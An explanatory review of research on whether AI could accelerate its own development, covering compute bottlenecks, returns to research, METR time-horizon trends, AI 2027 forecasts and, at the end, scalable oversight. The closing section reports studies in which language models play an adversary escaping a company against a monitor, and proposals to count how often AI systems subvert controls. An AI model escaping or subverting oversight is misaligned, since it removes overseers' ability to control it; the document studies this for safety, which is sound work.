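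The height of the ceiling depends on how far σ is below 1. The table gives the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays the same, using their formula with equal weights on labour and compute.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
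| Unlimited | 2.0 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, AI labour can never more than double research effort, and a tenfold increase in labour achieves most of that gain. If σ is 0.9, an explosion is also impossible in the long run, but a million times more labour still makes research 88 times as productive. A σ below 1 is therefore not enough to show that compute will prevent a dangerous acceleration.

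Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave σ = 2.58, well above 1.

In their second model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment costs more, so cheaper chips do not bring more experiments. Better algorithms do not help either, because they make the experiments and the final training runs more efficient by the same proportion. The estimate in this model was −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing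 without extra experiments.

The data are too poor to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 per cent of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. If the true ratio of research to training compute was constant, its level would not affect the estimates of σ, but if it changed much, both estimates could be wrong.

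The most important factor for the future is whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes the skill of making such predictions as a fixed multiplier, which leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. If AI systems kept getting better at it, the same compute would support ever more useful experiments and the bottleneck would ease.

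Adding AI labour can also run into limits unrelated to chips. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. AI may also help with only some of the algorithms that make up a system. If one part already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency, perfecting it can only double its speed, and further progress depends on the other parts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which the elasticity condition holds for a while and then fails.

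### Estimates of the speed and size of an explosion

Several researchers have estimated the returns to research effort from the history of particular fields. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

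| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

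Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated how quickly growth would accelerate if AI took over all of the research. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 2^−0.39, or about 76 per cent, as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the current doubling time for the efficiency of training. Nine doublings take

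4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software improves more than ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year takes about five weeks.

The result depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of discovery, whereas economists usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, growth takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

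A more serious problem is how short the later doublings are. The ninth takes about two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If no doubling could take less than three months, all nine would take 29 months, and software would never improve more than 1.5 times as fast as today. The calculation holds only if most of the later gains come from changes that don't require another large training run, such as further training of an existing model.

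Chan and colleagues list other reasons why the true returns could differ from the estimates. Compute grew rapidly during the period the data cover, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on that growth, in which case the returns would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of people publishing in a field, which misses those in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates considered here.

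Davidson and Houlden also estimated that an explosion would be about 60 per cent likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely to compress more than ten. These estimates of its total size depend on how far software can improve while running on the same chips before it reaches a limit, which nobody has measured.

Chan and colleagues' numbers show why that assumption matters. If software can become only 100 times as efficient, the explosion ends after 16 months and produces two and a half years of software progress at today's pace. If it can become a million times as efficient, the explosion ends after 19 months and produces seven and a half years of progress. The limit hardly affects when the explosion ends, but largely determines how much AI has changed by then. Both calculations also assume constant returns right up to the limit.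 Returns would more probably decline before then as the best remaining ideas ran out, which would make the explosion slower and might end it earlier.

Tadepalli objects that measuring software quality with a single number means treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If capability doesn't grow, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research, and if it grows without efficiency, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

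Tadepalli measured capability by combining growth in the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold.

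When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered published estimates and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. The more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

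### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported the growth rates they assume. He thinks the claim needs much stronger evidence than they have offered because it is so far from ordinary experience. He argues that research gets harder over time, that growth faces physical limits, and that bottlenecks slow progress because a process with many parts cannot go much faster than its slowest essential part. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

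The point about linear gains is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. The ECI shows the same pattern, rising 6.5 points each time compute is multiplied by 2.7. Yet in Cunningham and colleagues' model, such gains are enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if every point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. That condition depends on how better performance affects further research, and Thorstad's examples do not include this effect.

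To support his argument about rising difficulty, Thorstad would need to show that β is larger than λ when AI supplies the labour, and the estimates above put the two close together. His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because Whitfill and Wu's second model gives it some empirical support and nobody has yet measured σ well.

Thorstad was right in 2024 that the growth assumptions had little evidence behind them. The measurements published since then make an acceleration a reasonable possibility, but they are not the strong evidence he asks for. They also concern a smaller claim than the one he rejects, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' calculation make software 512 times as efficient. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, this corresponds to about 40 ECI points, or two and a half times the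 gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a very large change in less than a year and a half, but nobody knows how 40 points on a benchmark index compare with the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a person.

### Evidence from the companies

The most detailed outside study of AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

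Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

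Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Crossing that threshold would not mean that the elasticity condition holds.

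A doubled pace of progress could lead to three different futures. In one, AI doubles research effort once and adds nothing more. If λ and β are both 1 and effort otherwise triples every year, algorithmic progress is twice as fast at first, but the easy ideas also run out faster. After one year progress is only 20 per cent faster than it would have been without the doubling, and after two years only 6 per cent.

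If AI keeps contributing more as it improves, but by less than the threshold requires, the speed-up lasts but levels off at a finite multiple, because each gain brings a further, smaller gain. With Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 0.56 for the strength of the feedback, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would without feedback. METR's estimate is therefore about what we would expect from feedback well below the threshold. At a strength of 0.9, which is still below the threshold, the eventual speed-up would be tenfold.

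The pace would keep rising without more chips or staff only above the threshold. METR's estimate cannot show whether this would happen, because chips and staff were both growing in the two periods it compares. An acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

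By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved.

The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as saying that the loop runs on its own, according to Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*. The two statements can both be true. If the rest of the work has become harder, AI can do a large part of the work while total progress continues at its old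 pace. The four releases in five weeks may also reflect a decision to publish several versions of similar models. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, so the interview provides little evidence of how strong the feedback is.

Tests of how well AI systems make research decisions come closer to measuring the parameters of the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

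Better decisions would get more out of the same experiments and so ease the compute bottleneck, but a win rate doesn't show by how much. Part of the newer model's lead may also come from extra training compute, which the threshold leaves out.

| Evidence | Finding | Bearing on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey compared with ECI scores | 9% more research per point | Direct, but the survey is unreliable |
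| Claude against researchers on research decisions | Claude better 64% of the time, up from 50% | Partial: may loosen the compute bottleneck, by an unknown amount |
| METR on Anthropic | Progress about twice as fast | Weak: also fits a one-time speed-up |
| Google's October report | No significant acceleration overall | Weak: feedback may be small or recent |
| Kavukcuoglu's interview | Self-improvement a "major factor" | None: gives no amount |

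Companies could measure the feedback much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. A company could also randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, and see which make more progress. That experiment would be expensive, so the company could begin by asking its research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

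## Reading a date off a growth curve

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* that gave a date on which the human population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026. They assumed that people who communicate can cooperate against the hazards of nature, so that a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. They then fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. With t as the date in years, they obtained

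N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the predicted date. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

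The table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

The population stayed above the curve for three decades. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the curve only after about 1993, and on 13 November 2026 it was about 8.3 billion.

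The growth *rate* had fallen below the formula's much earlier. Between 1975 and 1993 the population grew by about 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula required 2.4 per cent. The population was already above the curve in 1975, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have missed the shortfall for 18 years.

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. But the 1960 paper did propose a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold families to just above two children. Rocha, who knew von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. On this reading, its point was that past data are a poor guide to systems that can regulate themselves.

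The paper also made its date look more secure than it was. The three researchers calculated that the same method would have given the date to within 300 years in Charlemagne's time, 110 years under Elizabeth I and 30 years under Napoleon, which made the estimates seem to be converging on the true date. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found two curves. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, and the curve that fits the data from 1700 to 2000 reaches it in 2030. Yakovenko attributes this change, which no fit to earlier data could have revealed, to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

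### Why early data fit several curves

A logistic quantity of size x has a growth rate of r(1 − x/K), where K is its ceiling. When x is a tenth of K, this is only a tenth below the growth rate of an exponential, r. Yakovenko's equation for the population before 1700 has a plus sign instead, giving a growth rate of r(1 + x/K), which is only a tenth above r when x is a tenth of K. In this equation, K is the size at which the growth rate has doubled, and the curve goes to infinity at a finite date.

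In the next table K is 100 and all three quantities have now reached 10. Time runs in doublings of the exponential curve.

| Time | −6 | −4 | −2 | Now | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.17 | 0.69 | 2.7 | 10 | 31 | 47 | 64 |
| Exponential | 0.16 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Singular | 0.14 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 10 | 57 | 267 | no value |

Up to the present, the logistic and singular curves stay within about 11 per cent of the exponential. Measurements with an error of that size could not tell the three apart, even after growth of more than sixtyfold. But the singular curve becomes infinite after another 3.5 doublings of the exponential, which is 14 months if the exponential doubles every four months. By then, the logistic curve is just over halfway to its ceiling.

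Even data from close to the turning point can fail to settle its date. Johansen and Sornette fitted population data up to 2000 with curves that became infinite in 2030, 2040 and 2050, and Yakovenko considers all three decent fits. Yakovenko's own model replaces the infinity with a peak, and it can match the slowdown since 2000 only if it starts from the 2030 curve. It then puts the peak at 8.23 billion people in 2030. By the United Nations' figures, the population has probably passed that level already, and the UN expects it to keep rising until the 2080s. So two careful extrapolations, made a generation after growth began to slow, differ by half a century on when it will end.

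### METR's time-horizon trend

The most influential growth curve in AI forecasting comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

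GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. That figure measures task difficulty, not how long the system works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that GPT-5 had an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR hires are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would often finish sooner.

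METR fits an exponential to the horizons of successive models. It found that an exponential matched the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It does not use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data would change the estimated ceiling enormously.

The doubling time seems to have shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives about four months.

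The first results of 2026 suggested even faster growth. In January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

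However, two models released two and a half months apart are a weak basis for a growth rate. Going from 5 to 12 hours in that time implies a doubling every two months. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the five-hour figure were exact, the doubling time could be anything from 20 days to two and a half years. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

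In November METR published results from a new set of tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Some of these abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

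### How measurement errors move the date

Errors in the level of the horizon affect a forecast differently from errors in its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those task times, as large as the usual difference in speed between two people, would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

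A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the date by about five months if the horizon doubles every four months, however distant the threshold is. The effect of a 10 per cent error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the threshold. It shifts the date by about two months for a threshold 5 doublings away and by eight months for one 20 doublings away.

Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon shows how these errors combine. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. Counting from February 2026, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time by about May 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months, and by about May 2028 if it doubles every seven. Including the confidence interval for the starting horizon widens the range to between July 2026, which has already passed, and January 2029.

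Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made growth look unusually fast while the leading models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. It cannot explain fast growth after early 2025, because the leading model's horizon was by then about 50 minutes.

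A larger doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every four months, they would trail the benchmark horizons by only about 20 months.

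Naam argues that performance on real assignments is improving much more slowly than METR's trend, so the delay between the two keeps growing. The evidence is a few months of data from OpenAI, with little or nothing from Anthropic. Real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete, which would keep an 80 per cent horizon low however capable the system was. Still, anyone using METR's trend to predict when a job will be automated needs a separate estimate of this gap and of whether it is closing.

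### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent within about three years. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated the time horizon to the point where AI systems would be better programmers than any human. It gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, put the probability of such faster-than-exponential growth at 45 per cent, before counting any help from AI in AI research.

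If the first doubling takes a time T, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting level does not appear in the formula, so the date is the same whether today's systems can do one-hour tasks or one-minute tasks.

The starting level also has little effect on when the curve reaches a finite threshold. The next table shows how many months a system would need to reach a one-month horizon if its first doubling takes four months.

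| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 22 |
| 1 minute | 53 | 30 |
| 1 microsecond | 156 | 39 |

On this curve, a system that could do only a microsecond of human work today would be able to do a month of it a little over three years from now. Evidence about what AI can do today therefore hardly affects the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. If each doubling is 5 per cent shorter than the last instead of 10, the curve reaches infinity in 80 months instead of 40. At 15 per cent it takes 27 months, and with no shortening the curve never reaches infinity.

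The pseudonymous blogger titotal made this curve a main target of criticism in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, agrees that the curve's strange behaviour had no adequate justification. Its writer had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to almost zero when experimenting with the forecasters' code.

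Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and paid a $500 reward, but they did not accept that the errors overturned their main conclusions. They also defended publishing a flawed model, arguing that it lets others see the reasoning behind a forecast, criticise it and build something better. Lifland released a revised model in June 2025, and titotal thought it answered some of the objections but not most of them.

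On Ord's reading, the infinity would mean only perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, so it is not by itself a good reason to reject the curve. The assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last is more doubtful, and the evidence for it so far is mixed. In this model the doubling time is always about a tenth of the time left before the infinity. If it was 185 days in the middle of 2024, it should have been about 149 days a year later, and ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2025 was 135. But the model also implies a doubling time of about 330 days in 2020, much longer than the historical figure of 210. A steady trend followed by a one-time increase in speed, perhaps from the introduction of reasoning models, would fit these figures at least as well.

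The scenario's published curve was also too high in its first year. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it showed an 80 per cent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5's had been 25 minutes in August. METR measured five hours for the best model of that winter, but that was a 50 per cent horizon. If the model's 80 per cent horizon was shorter in the same proportion as GPT-5's, it was just under an hour. Two months later Cotra's forecast, based on a steadier trend, proved too slow.

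### The forecasts of November 2026

The same group, now called the AI Futures Project, updated its forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the probability of that much acceleration in November had been below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

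The update's authors all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave the superhuman AI researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

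Their methods give different dates for the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
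| Staff reports of how much AI helps them, extrapolated exponentially | mid-2028 |

The dates lie within a year and a half of each other, but they support one another less than the results of five separate studies would, because most of the methods rely on recent data from or about one company, Anthropic. Several also assume that a trend observed over months will last another year. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. The group's model had also just failed a test, and the forecasters had not yet worked out why.

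Larger panels have been far more cautious. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The equivalent date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2116. The first date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. These answers predate almost all the acceleration described above, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would expect now. But the 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions shows that even experts' dates are only loosely tied to any particular growth rate.

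The two sets of forecasts overlap more than their central dates suggest. The researchers in 2023 also gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Both groups took a very early date seriously but disagreed about whether it was the likely one.

### Why the late tail is longer

These ranges are so wide because the crossing time is the starting gap divided by an uncertain rate. A gap of 10 doublings takes 10 years to close if it shrinks by one doubling a year, 20 years at half a doubling and 40 years at a quarter.

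Suppose a quantity must double ten times to cross a threshold, and every rate between a quarter of a doubling and one doubling a year is equally likely. The middle rate, 0.625, gives a crossing after 16 years. The faster half of the rates gives a crossing between years 10 and 16, and the slower half between years 16 and 40. The uncertainty about the rate is symmetrical, but the later range of dates is four times as long as the earlier one, because lowering the rate by a fixed amount adds more time than raising it by the same amount saves.

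Uncertainty about the shape of the curve makes the date more uncertain still. If the first doubling takes a year, the 10 doublings take 6.5 years when each is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and almost 16 years when each is 10 per cent longer. If there is any chance that growth stops below the threshold, the average crossing time is infinite, so forecasters do better to give a median or the probability of a crossing by a given year.

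A long tail of late dates also means the forecast date can keep moving later without anyone having reasoned badly. The next table assumes the same equally likely rates and a forecaster who learns only whether the crossing has happened.

| Years from now | Chance that the crossing has happened | Median further wait if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 6.0 years |
| 12 | 22% | 6.5 years |
| 16 | 50% | 6.9 years |
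| 20 | 67% | 6.7 years |
| 25 | 80% | 5.8 years |

For 15 years this forecaster would honestly report that the crossing was about six or seven years away. Throughout that time, the chance of a crossing by year 40 is 100 per cent, though critics might take the repeated delays as proof that it will never come. Someone who also measures how fast the gap is closing can predict the date much better. If the gap has shrunk by five doublings after five years, the crossing is probably five years away. If it has shrunk by only one and a quarter, the crossing is probably 35 years away.

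For planning, the median is often the wrong date to use. Suppose a country needs eight years to build a defence against an AI capability, and the crossing time is the one in the example. If it aims to finish by the median date, it will start in year 8 and have an even chance of being too late. To be sure of finishing in time, it must start by year 2, and may then have to maintain the defence for up to 30 years before needing it. Measures that are cheap to maintain or useful anyway, such as better software security, are therefore better suited to early preparation. Costly restrictions are easier to justify if they take effect only when measured capabilities reach a stated level, provided they can take effect faster than those capabilities grow.

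## Whether oversight can keep up with capability

Restrictions that take effect at a measured level of capability work only if someone can still tell what AI systems can do and what they are doing. Scalable oversight refers to methods for weaker judges to supervise stronger AI systems. There are two opposite "eventually" arguments about its prospects.

The pessimistic argument holds that AI capability grows and human judgement does not. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents in companies, gives an asymptotic version of this argument, in which the variety of things a group of agents might do grows combinatorially with the number of agents and tools, while the variety a human mind can handle is fixed, so unaided human oversight must fail.

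The framework measures variety as entropy, the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which grows much more slowly than the word "combinatorially" suggests. Ten agents with eight options each have about a billion possible combinations of actions, or 30 bits of entropy. Twenty agents have about a billion billion combinations but only 60 bits. Entropy still eventually exceeds any fixed oversight capacity as agents are added, but overseers can delay this by limiting each agent's options. For example, thirty agents with two options each have the same 30 bits of entropy as ten agents with eight.

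Optimists dispute the assumption that overseers will be unaided. If AI also helps the overseers, oversight grows too, and the outcome depends on whether oversight or capability grows faster and which starts ahead.

### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define three quantities for the oversight of AI research. Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. Because checking takes time and money, a company may achieve much less oversight than its capacity allows, so the gap can widen even while capacity grows.

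Automation can help oversight keep up with capability. It frees researchers from routine work, and AI systems leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously, which human employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer errors. But automated researchers produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Companies may employ fewer people able to check this work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing it themselves. Each decision also matters more if progress speeds up.

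Whether code review can keep up depends on how much checking each line needs and how much faster tools make reviewers. Anthropic's staff now merge eight times as much code as before. If each line still needs as much checking, demand for review has also risen eightfold, and tools that make reviewers four times as fast meet only half of it. If the new code has far fewer errors per line, demand may hardly have risen.

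Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on such effects. They want companies to record how researchers divide their time, how often AI systems subvert controls, and how many errors re-examination finds in work that passed review. Until companies do so, most evidence on relative growth rates comes from experiments.

### Overseers and adversaries in four games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had more than a dozen language models play four games, with each model playing both overseer and adversary. In the party game Mafia, a group tries to identify the one player secretly working against it. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer judges which is right. In the code game, the adversary hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. The fourth game simulates an AI system trying to escape from a company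 while a monitor tries to stop it.

Each model received one Elo rating per game as an overseer and another as an adversary. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the adversary's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9 per cent.

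The researchers then compared skill at each game with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. They proposed that a model cannot play at all below some level of general ability, that above this level its skill rises in a straight line, and that skill plateaus at a second, higher level. Results from a simple counting game fit all three parts of this curve, with the plateau starting where models found the perfect strategy.

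The slopes differed greatly between the four oversight games. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the adversary's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Adversary's skill as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
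| Code | Nearly flat, from a higher start | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

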